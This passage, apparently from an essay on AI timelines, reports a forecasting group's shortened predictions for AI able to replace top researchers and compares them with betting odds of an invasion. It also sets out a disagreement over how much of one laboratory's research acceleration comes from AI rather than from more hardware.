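That group has since shortened its forecasts sharply. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, 2026, all contributors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In December, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) cited the update as a reason to slow AI development urgently.

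If the new forecasts are right, there is much less time for a war to come first. The betting odds given earlier imply about a 10% chance of an invasion each year. At that rate, the chance of an invasion is roughly one in ten by the end of 2027 and about one in two by the end of 2033.

The main evidence for the shorter forecasts is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. The evaluation group METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli argues that the share is below 50%, because a laboratory with more productive researchers also has reason to buy more chips for their experiments. If Tadepalli is right, the progress behind these forecasts depends more on new hardware than METR's figure implies, and a trade shock in 2027 could still delay the predicted AI.
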